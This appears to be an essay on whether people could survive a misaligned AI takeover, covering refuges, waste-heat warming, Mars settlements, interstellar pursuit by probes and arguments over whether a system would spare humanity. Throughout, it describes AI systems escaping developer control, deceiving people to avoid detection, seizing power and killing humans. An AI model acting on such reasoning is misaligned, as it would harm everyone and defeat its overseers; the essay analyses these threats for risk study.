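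Sabotage can stop a project only if rivals recognise the danger and act before the system escapes. In July 2026, OpenAI failed for weeks to understand what agents on its own computers were doing. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less than the developer. If it waited for clear proof that the developer had lost control, there might already be copies of the system elsewhere, and bombing the data centre would destroy only one of them.

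## Remote communities and refuges on Earth

If neither treaties nor rival systems stop a powerful AI system from expanding, some people might still survive because they live far from anything it would use. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) cites an estimate by the campaign group Survival International that there are more than 100 "largely uncontacted" peoples who prefer to be left alone. They live without modern technology, so the collapse of the outside world might hardly affect them. Whether they could outlast the AI system depends on whether it searches for them and, if it doesn't, on what it does to the planet.

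### Whether an AI system could reach everyone

In 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether an AI system could kill every human being. The study did not consider whether a system would try, and it did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors as extinction. Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong.

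The team found no plausible way for an AI system to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter.

Vermeer and his colleagues could not rule out extinction by engineered disease. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The main obstacle for the AI system would be communities that cut themselves off when they heard of the disease, because the system would have to find a way to reach them.

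The team considered deliberate heating of the planet a true extinction threat, although they were unsure how AI would help bring it about. Isolation would not protect people, because the heating could leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists four things the RAND team thought an AI system would need in any of these scenarios: the objective of causing human extinction, access to the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping while it avoided detection, and the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers. Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, but that someone could plausibly build a system with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

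For remote communities, the AI system's most important ability is running without human maintainers. The RAND team expected that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down. The system might then stop working before it reached the last survivors. The research group AI Impacts argues that a system that killed the people who run power grids and make computer chips would destroy what sustains it. The system might be able to do their work itself, but it could not be confident of this without testing the whole supply chain.

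A cautious system therefore has a reason to keep some engineers and factory workers alive until its machines can replace them. It doesn't need hunters on a distant island, who are safe only if it breaks down or leaves them alone.

### A system that can wait

A system can gain control of people without killing most of them. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered. Critics of the RAND study argue that an AI system could likewise take control long before it was able to kill everyone, and would then have no need to hurry. They also object that a superintelligence could use methods other than the three that the team examined.

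The RAND team shows that a sudden extinction would be difficult, but this is much less reassuring if the system has decades to act. A system in control could build and test robots over that time while people still ran the power stations, and it would no longer have to hide what it was doing. People living under it would have to survive for as long as it lasted.

Having many separate communities gives only limited protection. Suppose there are 100, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of being found and destroyed. On average, about 13 remain after a century and about one after 228 years. The chance that any are left after 500 years is 0.4%. Starting with 1,000 communities adds only about 114 years to the time until an average of one remains.

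The survivors could do better by spreading. If each community founds a new one more often than once every fifty years, their number grows on average despite the losses. This does not require advanced technology, since Polynesians settled island after island by canoe. But boats and new settlements are easier to spot than a village that stays where it is, and a system that gets better at searching would raise the 2% loss rate.

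### Refuges for disasters that end

Most research on refuges concerns other kinds of disaster. Beckstead describes building a refuge as a bet that a catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they can then help civilisation recover in a way that people outside could not. Many disasters don't meet all three conditions. Earthquakes leave too many survivors for a refuge to matter. At the other extreme, Beckstead classes runaway AI as "overkill", because such a powerful hostile force could probably destroy any survivors easily. Refuges also do little against permanent damage to the environment. Beckstead sees the most promise in food crises and social collapse, where a refuge could keep a well-organised group together with supplies and the right skills.

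Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, are more hopeful. They argue that catastrophes become rapidly less likely as they become more severe, so one that kills everybody outside a refuge may well be survivable inside it. If each step up a scale of severity is a tenth as likely as the one before, a refuge that can withstand one step more than unprotected people can will protect its occupants from 90% of the disasters that would kill everyone outside. This is a good argument about asteroids and volcanoes, but it doesn't carry over to a hostile system, which can increase its efforts if it finds survivors.

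A refuge's design depends largely on how long it has to last. Swiss communal bunkers hold food for about four and a half months, according to Beckstead, and one American company sells shelters meant to last from six months to five years. American nuclear submarines can stay underwater for more than 90 days. In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, Turchin and Green (2017) propose using such submarines, or vessels derived from them, as refuges. They think these vessels could supply energy, oxygen, fresh water and perhaps food for years. The submarine would eventually have to dock, and they suggest preparing an island for this.

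An island can support people for much longer. Turchin and Green look for one several thousand kilometres from large settlements and away from shipping routes, preferably without an airfield. It should have fertile land, fresh water, its own sources of energy, and hills high enough for people to escape a tsunami. They suggest a population of 100 to 1,000, because too small a group would suffer genetic problems and too large a group would be hard to govern.

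One of their best candidates is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean. It is about 3,000 kilometres from Réunion, and the return voyage takes 28 days. About 45 people live there at a scientific station, alongside some 3,000 sheep. But it has no large trees, so survivors might never be able to leave unless they had brought shipbuilding materials or planted trees.

Distance and quarantine have worked against disease. New Caledonia and American Samoa had no deaths from the 1918 influenza. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges* examines China and Western Australia, which both tried hard to keep COVID-19 out. While the paper was under review, China was struggling to contain the Omicron variant and Western Australia decided to open its borders. People in a refuge need to know when they can come out, even when the threat is a virus, which cannot plan.

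### Hiding from a system that searches

Some qualities that help people wait out a disaster would also help them avoid a hostile AI system, but usually for a different reason.

| Quality | In a disaster that ends | Against a system that searches |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficiency | People can wait until conditions improve | No deliveries reveal the refuge, but the danger may never end |
| Numbers | Enough people survive to rebuild a population | Many separate sites take longer to find, but a large site is harder to hide |
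| Distance | Keeps out disease, fallout and looters | Makes the refuge more expensive to reach |
| Secrecy | Keeps hungry outsiders away from the food | The main protection, and hard to restore once lost |

A refuge is hard to keep secret, even from people. During the Cold War, the American government built a secret bunker for Congress under a hotel in West Virginia. Beckstead notes that a journalist exposed it, and it is no longer in use. A superintelligence could examine satellite images, building records and purchases from all over the world at once.

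A refuge also needs enough people to avoid inbreeding, and each of them might reveal its location. Turchin and Green cite estimates of the minimum population that range from about 50 for short-term survival to 500 for the long term. If each person has an independent 0.1% chance per year of revealing the location, the annual risk is 5% for a group of 50 and 39% for a group of 500.

Moving underground hides people from view but creates other signs of their presence. In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) suggest that refuges that don't depend on the surface could make food chemically and get rid of waste heat through networks of pipes, near running groundwater or in ice. These measures would help people survive a long time below ground, but warm groundwater or melting ice might reveal their location to a system with good sensors.

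Many remote peoples remain isolated even though outsiders know where they live. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, try to kill anyone who approaches, but their weapons would not stop a modern army. They remain isolated because nobody with the power to overcome them has chosen to do so.

Turchin and Green think a hostile AI system might also leave small, harmless groups alone if hunting them took too many resources, but they warn that its decision could change over time. The system's growth alone could change it. If searching the whole Earth would take 1% of the system's annual resources today, and those resources double every year, the same search would take about a thousandth of 1% after ten years.

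Remoteness could be a much better defence against a system that cannot maintain itself than against an expanding optimiser with its own factories. Turchin and Green imagine a large army of drones that receives a wrong command or a computer virus and begins attacking people indiscriminately. People on an island without robots might survive until the drones ran out of fuel and ammunition and the attacks stopped.

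### Heat as a side effect

Vermeer writes that none of the RAND team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, partly because a system heating the planet would have to hide this from people who could stop it. A system already in control would not have to hide anything. It could also heat the planet unintentionally, through the same waste heat that rival AI systems would release as they grew.

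Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Humanity uses 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, while the Earth absorbs roughly 240 watts per square metre of sunlight. After six doublings, humanity's energy use would reach about 2.5 watts per square metre, or about 1% of the absorbed sunlight. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps nearly 4 watts per square metre.

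Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a simple model to estimate how far such heat would warm a planet. The Earth has to radiate away as much energy as it receives, and the energy it radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. If *q* is the waste heat divided by the absorbed sunlight, and *T*₀ is the surface temperature without the waste heat, the warming is

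Δ*T* = *T*₀[(1 + *q*)^(1/4) − 1].

With *T*₀ at 288 kelvin, or 15°C, this gives the following results:

| Doublings from today | Energy use (terawatts) | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Surface warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 1,300 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 10,000 | 20 | 6 |
| 12 | 82,000 | 160 | 40 |
| 13 | 160,000 | 320 | 69 |

After about twelve and a half doublings, the waste heat equals the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The Earth then has to radiate twice as much energy, so its temperature rises by a factor of the fourth root of 2, about 1.19. Its effective temperature, the temperature of a simple radiating body that gives off as much heat as the Earth does, rises by nearly 50 degrees, from 255 to 303 kelvin. The surface, which the atmosphere keeps warmer, would heat up by about 54 degrees.

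Warming would endanger people well before then. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which rapid warming of about 6 degrees might cause global biodiversity to collapse, and other research suggesting that about 12 degrees would make large areas uninhabitable for mammals such as humans. At about 42 degrees, the planet could begin to lose its water. Balbi and Lingam think their temperature estimates are too low, because the model leaves out atmospheric changes that would add to the warming.

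An enclave can therefore fail even if nobody attacks it or knows that it exists. Turchin and Green suggest that people might survive about 45 degrees of warming on mountainous polar islands, or on the Himalayan plateau above 4,000 metres, and repopulate the Earth once it cooled. But an expanding optimiser would keep producing heat for as long as its machines ran, and would produce more if it built more of them.

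### How much growth this assumes

How long the thirteen doublings take depends on the growth rate. Human energy use has grown by about 2% a year since the start of the industrial age, doubling every 35 years. At that rate, waste heat would match absorbed sunlight in about 440 years. At 1% a year, this would take almost 900 years. If an automated economy doubled its energy use every year, waste heat would reach that level in less than 13 years, and the 6 degrees of warming would come after nine.

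Nobody knows whether machines could build power stations that fast. To double its energy use in a year, the system would have to add as much capacity as already existed. But slower growth or greater efficiency would only postpone the problem. If the system released only a tenth as much heat for each unit of energy, it would delay the problem by a little over three doublings of its energy use.

The calculation also assumes that the energy comes from sources such as nuclear fuel, which would otherwise not release it as heat. Solar panels on the ground warm the Earth less, because the surface would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. They add heat mainly by being darker than what they cover. In Balbi and Lingam's model, ideal panels add at most about 30% as much heat as nuclear plants of the same power. Covering the entire planet with perfectly black panels would add about 100 watts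 per square metre and warm the surface by roughly 27 degrees, but people would lose their farmland to the panels long before that.

A system might limit the heat for its own benefit, since its computers need cooling. This would protect people only if the heating stopped early enough. Many computer chips work at 70°C, and a system that protected only its hardware could tolerate a climate that would kill everyone in an enclave.

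The AI system could also cool the planet by blocking sunlight, for example with reflective particles in the air or shades in space. After nine doublings, the Earth would have to absorb about 8% less sunlight to stay at its present temperature. After twelve, it would have to absorb two thirds less, and crops would probably fail even though the air would be no warmer than today.

Moving industry off the planet would remove its heat from Earth without blocking sunlight. Machines in space can radiate heat over a much larger area, and Balbi and Lingam note that some industry could go to lifeless worlds. The system could then keep growing without warming Earth, as long as it did not send the energy back to Earth for use.

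Moving most of the industry into space would only delay the warming, however, if the rest kept growing. If the system put 99% of its industry in space and left 1% on Earth, and both parts doubled every year, the Earth would reach each level of warming less than seven years later than if all of it had stayed. To keep an enclave habitable, the system would have to stop expanding on Earth. It would also have to let enough sunlight through, because enough solar collectors around the Sun could make the Earth too dark and cold to farm.

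## Mars and settlements around other stars

In 2012 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, visited Elon Musk's rocket factory. Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness in the event of a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation on Earth. According to Magzter's *The Control Key*, Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats. In Gizmodo's account, which cites the New York Times, Hassabis replied that the plan would work so long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. Musk had reportedly not thought of this, and soon afterwards he invested in DeepMind.

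Fox News gives a slightly different version, in which the AI that destroys the colony arrives with the settlers. Either version is possible. A colony on Mars would escape the waste heat that might make the whole Earth uninhabitable. But a system on Earth could send machines or messages after the settlers, who would probably depend on AI systems of their own.

### Two planets and one danger

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* that settling other planets protects humanity only against disasters that strike each planet separately. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes a passage in which Ord calls the risk from unaligned AI "almost completely correlated" between planets, so if it affects one, it will probably affect them all.

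Suppose one asteroid has a 10% chance of destroying Earth in some period, and another, unrelated asteroid has a 10% chance of destroying Mars. The chance of losing both planets is 1%. Now suppose instead that an AI system on Earth has a 10% chance of destroying Earth and, if it does, a 95% chance of then destroying Mars. The chance of losing both is 9.5%, so having a second planet reduces the risk by only a twentieth.

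### A system that arrives as a message

Rendall, whose forum post quotes Ord, thinks this overstates the correlation. Rendall is answering Thorstad's argument about longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Thorstad points out that if extinction risk stays high, humanity probably has a short future, so preventing any one disaster achieves less than longtermists suppose. Humanity can expect about nine more centuries if the risk stays at 10% per century, but about 9,000 if it falls to 0.01% after the first century. Thorstad doubts that settling space would cause such a fall, although his argument excludes AI.

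Rendall replies that only a few settlements have to survive. An AI system that spreads as information needs a receiver as well as a sender. Some settlers may have left Earth to get away from everyone else, for religious or moral reasons or to preserve humanity, and they could refuse all contact. This would close the fastest route to them. At ten million bits a second, a one-terabyte AI model could reach Mars in about nine days, while a spacecraft usually needs more than six months.

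Rendall concedes that such a ban could not be fully enforced. Even totalitarian states could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be very good at tempting people to tune in. Rendall suggests that settlers might use their own superintelligence to block messages, or give up modern technology. But settlers who rely on their own superintelligence have to solve the problem they fled from. Giving up technology is hardly possible on Mars, where people need machines to breathe. A commenter on the post adds that settlements may long depend on Earth for manufactured goods, and people who need deliveries can't refuse all contact.

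Another commenter answers that a colony only has to outlast a disaster on Earth and then send people back, so it doesn't have to be fully independent. Like a refuge on Earth, such a colony helps only if the disaster ends before the colony's supplies run out.

### Machines that need no receiver

An AI system can also send machines, which work even if no one is listening. One commenter notes that an automated probe is much easier to send than a colony of people, and that a present-day spacecraft takes only about ten years to reach Pluto. Settlements would be more fragile than cities on Earth, because a hole in a wall could kill everyone inside.

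Rendall thinks distance would favour the defenders, who could see an attack coming and prepare for it. Distance also protects them from some weapons. A commenter cites an estimate that a laser is effective only up to about one light-second against a target that can react, and Mars never comes closer to Earth than about 180 light-seconds, though the political scientist Daniel Deudney has warned that giant lasers might strike across the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross the Earth. But the idea that defence is easier comes from studies of wars between human states. Against machines, the advantage depends on what the defenders can do with the warning. A few thousand settlers who knew months ahead that machines were coming from a whole industrial planet might still be unable to stop them.

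Rendall imagines ten settlements in the solar system, some of which cut themselves off. If each has an independent 20% chance of keeping every message out, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. But if there is also a 90% chance that the system sends machines able to destroy all ten, the chance that anyone survives drops to about 9%, and adding settlements barely raises it. Whether the system would have any reason to attack is a separate question.

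### More places to build a dangerous system

Every settlement advanced enough to survive may also be able to build a dangerous AI system. Another commenter on Rendall's post argues that colonising the galaxy could therefore make extinction more likely. Only one colony has to build such a system, and nobody could supervise colonies that are light-years apart.

Suppose Earth and Mars each have an independent 10% chance of building a destructive system, and such a system reaches and destroys the other planet with probability *r*. There is a 1% chance that both planets build one and an 18% chance that exactly one does, so the chance of losing both planets is 1% + 18% × *r*. If *r* is 95%, the chance is about 18%, compared with 10% if people had stayed on Earth. The second planet reduces the risk only if *r* is below one half. This threshold is the same for any chance of building such a system,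 provided both planets have the same chance. With ten planets and a system that is certain to spread to all of them, the risk is 65%.

Settlers could improve these odds by agreeing never to build such systems. The commenter suggests having independent AI systems watch every colony for dangerous technology, but warns that this could turn into tyranny.

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett suggests that separate planets could serve as test sites for advanced AI, and that if one failed, the others could learn from it. This relies on the distance between planets to contain the AI. It could work if the system can't build or commandeer a spacecraft and nobody on another planet will run code it sends.

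### Whether people would get there first

Garrett doubts that people will have settled other planets before superintelligence arrives. He thinks it could arrive within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades or even centuries. AI research can advance by computation alone, but spaceflight must also overcome limits on energy and materials, and the effects of space on human bodies. Garrett adds that AI is likely to be a key tool for solving these problems, so people may need AI to build the settlements meant to protect them from it.

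He expects other civilisations to face the same timing problem, which might explain why astronomers have found no sign of them. On optimistic assumptions about how often life and intelligence arise, the number of civilisations sending radio signals in our galaxy is about 0.01 times the number of years each one lasts. If AI ends them after 100 to 200 years, only one or two should exist at a time.

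Our failure to detect other civilisations is weak evidence for this. Garrett notes that biologists often think intelligent life is many orders of magnitude rarer. If it is a million times rarer, we should expect about 0.01 civilisations in the galaxy even if each lasts a million years, which would be enough to explain why we have detected none. An AI system that destroyed its makers might also itself spread through space, and Garrett agrees that machines would be well suited to this. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that it is hard to explain why a civilisation with advanced AI and automated industry would not send out at least some quiet probes. Garrett's point about timing doesn't depend on any of this, and nobody has yet set foot on Mars.

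### A pursuit between the stars

Suppose some people do leave in time and head for another star at a tenth of the speed of light. An AI system sends a probe after them 100 years later, when their ship is 10 light-years away. The probe travels at half the speed of light and gains 0.4 light-years every year, so it catches the ship after 25 years, 12.5 light-years from the Sun.

In general, if the ship travels at speed *v*, the probe at speed *u* and the lead is *h* years, the probe needs *vh*/(*u* − *v*) years. A lead ten times as long buys ten times as much time. With a lead of 100 years, the results are:

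| Ship's speed (% of light speed) | Probe's speed (% of light speed) | Years from the probe's launch until it catches the ship | Distance from the Sun (light-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 99 | 11 | 11 |
| 50 | 80 | 167 | 133 |
| 80 | 99 | 421 | 417 |

A ship as fast as the probe would never be caught while it kept moving, but settlers must eventually stop. The slow ship would take 200 years to reach a star 20 light-years away, and the probe could fly straight there and arrive 60 years before the settlers. At the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, the settlers would have about 66 years to prepare before the probe arrived.

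### How cheap a fast probe might be

The pursuer is likely to be faster because it can be much smaller. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes probes that carry a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself and other equipment from the material it finds. The paper assumes the replicator could weigh as little as 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighs about a gram and can build a tree. A fixed launcher in space accelerates the probe, so the probe needs rockets only to slow down at its destination.

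Braking is expensive. The relativistic rocket equation is

Δ*v* = *c* tanh[*k* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)],

where Δ*v* is the speed to lose, *c* is the speed of light, *m*₀ is the mass before braking and *m*₁ the mass afterwards. The constant *k* measures how good the rocket is, and Armstrong and Sandberg put it at about 0.04 for nuclear fission. Stopping from a tenth of light speed then takes about 12.5 tonnes at launch for every tonne that arrives. Stopping from half of light speed takes about a million.

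That ratio is practical for a 30-gram replicator, because the whole probe would weigh only about 35 tonnes at launch. A ship carrying people that weighed 1,000 tonnes on arrival would have to weigh about a billion tonnes at launch to make the same journey. At a tenth of light speed, the ship would weigh only 12,500 tonnes at launch, but launching it would still take about twelve times as much energy as launching the faster probe.

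A probe that only has to destroy its target doesn't need to brake. One kilogram moving at 99% of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 130 million tonnes of TNT. Hitting a ship that can change course would be very difficult, but a settlement on a planet would be an easier target because the planet's orbit is predictable.

Launching the 35-tonne probe would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in 18 months, if the launcher wastes half its power. Armstrong and Sandberg expect an advanced civilisation to have far more energy than that. They describe a Dyson swarm, a vast collection of mirrors and generators around the Sun, which machines could build by taking Mercury apart. The machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to mine material for more panels, which would power more mining. They would finish dismantling Mercury after 31 years.

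The finished swarm could power the launch in about eight millionths of a second. The six hours in the paper's title are how long the swarm would need to launch two fusion-powered probes at each of some 760 million galaxies. That would take 11,400 years if replicators had to weigh 500 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as an upper limit. But chasing one group of settlers takes only one probe, which the swarm could launch in about two minutes even if it carried a 500-tonne replicator and used fission rockets.

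Nobody has built any of this machinery. *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) describes a simpler model of how civilisations spread, which the astronomer David Kipping prefers. The model leaves out particular mechanisms because guesses about advanced technology often age badly. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the weakest. At 99% of light speed, a speck of dust could destroy a probe, so they would send 40 to each galaxy to be confident that one arrived. By their formula, ten times as much dust would raise the number of probes per galaxy to hundreds of trillions. Dust is much denser between the stars of our own galaxy, but a pursuer flying 12.5 light-years would cover only about a billionth of the distance to the farthest galaxies in their plan.

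### Beyond the reach of light

Known physics does provide one separation that no technology could cross, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a signal leaving Earth now can never reach a galaxy currently more than 16.5 billion light-years away. Cosmologists call this boundary the event horizon. We can still see many galaxies beyond it by the light they gave off long ago, but we will never see them as they are today (*Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, 2025).

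A superintelligence could not cross the cosmological horizon, because nothing travels through space faster than light. *Riding Gravity Away from Doomsday* (Sen, 2015) applies the same reasoning to vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Vacuum decay could not travel between regions that the expansion of the universe had pulled far enough apart, so Sen recommends that people spread out as quickly as possible.

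The expansion of the universe will never separate Earth from Mars or from nearby stars, because gravity holds together the solar system, our galaxy and the Local Group, the group of about 55 galaxies that includes ours. People would have to leave the Local Group and wait for expansion to separate them from Earth. In the long run, distances between groups of galaxies double about every 12 billion years, and two groups can no longer affect each other once they are about 17 billion light-years apart. The Virgo cluster of galaxies is now 50 million light-years away, so that distance would have to double more than eight times, which would take roughly 100 billion years. Ord estimates that the Local Group will be completely cut off in about 150 billion years, after which a disaster in one group could no longer spread to another.

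Even this guarantee assumes that the expansion keeps accelerating. Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reports evidence from June that it still is. But *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (2026) finds that recent galaxy surveys favour a weakening of dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration. Under one model's assumptions, there is a 93.8% probability that dark energy has a negative minimum, which would eventually make the universe contract. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls such a collapse a remote possibility. If it happened, regions that had lost contact could come back within reach of each other.

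### Fleeing towards the horizon

People could try to get out of reach sooner by flying towards the horizon themselves. Armstrong and Sandberg think a group could escape if it left fast enough and its pursuers learned its direction too late. This works only if the pursuers are hardly any faster. If the group travels at a constant speed *v* and its pursuers at a constant speed *u*, both relative to the galaxies they pass, Ord's figures imply that the group needs a lead of about 16.5 billion years multiplied by (1 − *v*/*u*) when the two speeds are close. A group travelling at 98% of light speed would need a lead of about 170 million years over pursuers travelling at 99%. Hiding the direction of flight would probably help more than speed.

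A dominant power could prevent such escapes by reaching the destinations first. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that it might fill most of the reachable universe with "police probes", even if it had no other use for the space. Some of these probes would lose contact with their origin. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) finds that if a civilisation spreads faster than about 26% of the speed of light, most of it can never send a signal home. But a probe that can't send a signal home can still pursue its original goal. Crossing the horizon would therefore protect people from a system on Earth only if none of the system's probes had settled near their destination.

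## Whether the system would leave an enclave alone

If the system can reach every enclave, the people inside survive only if it has some reason to spare them. Some optimists think it would need little reason, because the solar system is large enough for a superintelligence to take all it wanted elsewhere. Yudkowsky answers them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) by asking what a system that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth.

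### The price of Earth's sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions. At the Earth's distance *d*, its light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc with an area of π*R*². Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R*/2*d*)².

With *R* at 6.37 million metres and *d* at 149.6 billion metres, the share is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. That is still about 170,000 terawatts, more than 8,000 times the power humanity uses.

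Leaving a simple gap in the collectors would lose the system more sunlight than Yudkowsky's figure. The Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth, so collectors at Mercury's distance would have to leave a hole big enough for people on Earth to see the whole Sun. About 14 parts in a million of the Sun's output would pass through the hole, and nearly all of it would miss the Earth. The system could catch the stray light with more collectors farther out, so Yudkowsky's figure is the least sunlight it would have to give up to keep the Earth fully lit.

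### Why the system might refuse a cheap favour

Yudkowsky compares the request to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a $170 billion fortune, for $77, which is the same share of his wealth. Arnault can afford it, but Yudkowsky expects him to refuse because the payment serves none of his purposes. Arnault also couldn't grant every such request, because his money would run out after about 2.2 billion payments and there are far more possible things to spend $77 on.

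People could not count on buying the sunlight either, because the system could probably produce more value with it than they could offer in return. The same obstacle limits trade in Thompson's model.

Commenters on the essay objected that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. One added that people would only be asking to keep something they already have. These are fair objections to the example, but Yudkowsky's narrower point is that being rich enough to do a favour does not make anyone want to do it. A system that did want people to live would not need a large solar system to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or five millionths of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

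Developers might try to build a system that takes a few gigawatts of power and then stops expanding. Yudkowsky replies that if OpenAI's AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. A lazy system might also build a hard-working one to serve it. An enclave would therefore be left alone only if every powerful system took little, or if the ones that took little restrained the rest.

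### Caring a little about the right thing

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares discusses a more hopeful possibility, that an AI system might keep people because it liked them. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, but many of those that remain are there for this reason. Soares thinks, however, that making a system care even a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem".

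Soares thinks the hard part is making the system care about the right thing, and keep caring about it as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, so a weak wish may not be much easier to instil than a strong one. In *niceness is unnatural*, he argues that human kindness involves many details that a very different mind would fill in differently.

Soares considers it moderately likely that a system would care slightly about something resembling people. But such a system might still replace people with an improved imitation, just as people who care about nature might remake it, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website of his and Yudkowsky's book, adds that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, since it could act that way for many reasons.

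The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputes this in a reply to Soares. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more on protecting nature, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI system's preferences are similarly messy, one of them may well favour the civilisation that built it. Christiano could accept a 50% probability that a system would care a little, but not one as low as 10%. He grants that a tiny preference against people would matter just as much.

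### The case for survival

Ryan Greenblatt makes the hopeful case in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He assumes that misaligned systems have seized effectively all power, and distinguishes three ways people might die during or after the takeover.

The systems may kill people in order to win power or keep it. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the systems are fairly weak, because they would then find it harder to be sure of winning without killing. A remote enclave would be relatively safe from this, since it would not be in their way. Industrial expansion may also kill people as a side effect, for example through waste heat, and this would reach every enclave on Earth. The systems may also want to harm people or change them beyond recognition, perhaps because people featured so heavily in their training. Distance would then give an enclave little protection,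 because the systems would be looking for people.

Greenblatt's main argument is that keeping people alive would delay the system's industrial expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. According to Ord, the farthest galaxies a signal could ever reach are now 16.5 billion light-years away. Each year of delay shortens that radius by about one light-year. Because volume grows with the cube of the radius, a year's delay loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion of the reachable universe, or one part in 5.5 billion. A month's delay loses about one part in 66 billion.

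A very weak motive could therefore be enough. It might come from the system's own preferences or from trade, since aliens it meets later might offer something in exchange for living humans. Greenblatt also considers acausal trade, in which parties cooperate without contact because each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. In Christiano's example, people who had kept control of their AI could simulate systems that wrongly believe they have won, and reward those that treat humans kindly. A system that can't tell whether it is in such a simulation would then have a reason to be kind.

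Soares finds such schemes implausible. Even if they work, one buyer might pay more for people frozen in storage than for people living freely.

Greenblatt also lists ways in which a weak motive could fail. The system may be so impatient that even a month matters. Several systems may be racing one another, so that none can afford to slow down. Or a system may simply never get round to something that matters so little to it. He puts the chance of at least a weak motive at 85%, and the chance that it would not be enough at 20%, which leaves about a 70% chance that it exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives as well, he reaches these estimates:

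| Cause of death | Deaths on a large scale | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high share of people die | 15% |
| Wish to harm or change people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| Winning or keeping power | About 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The bottom row assumes that industry has not already caused extinction. Overall, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years of a takeover. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so expected deaths come to 25% + 75% × 35%, or roughly half of everyone alive.

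Survivors would not necessarily stay where they were. Sheltering people takes fewer resources than preserving the Earth, so a system with a weak motive to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and keep people in shelters, which would save an enclave's members but destroy the enclave.

Greenblatt describes these notes as low-effort, and he later became less optimistic. He raised the chance that industry would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of something close to extinction at about 25%. He gave a 35% chance that a system would itself care enough to use more than one part in ten billion of its resources to keep people alive. He remained more hopeful about trade, giving a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive to keep people alive, provided that the system cares about such trades and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

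Estimates like these can change a lot without new evidence. One commenter on Soares's essay first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to 20%.

### Few deaths or almost everyone

In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, Levin argues that a disaster that kills about half of humanity is unlikely. People who saw the oceans begin to boil would fight desperately, and either they would defeat the system early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Defences also tend to hold for a while and then collapse. In a pandemic, for example, hospitals keep deaths low until they are overwhelmed. Levin compares this with fatal air crashes. Roughly half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill an intermediate share.

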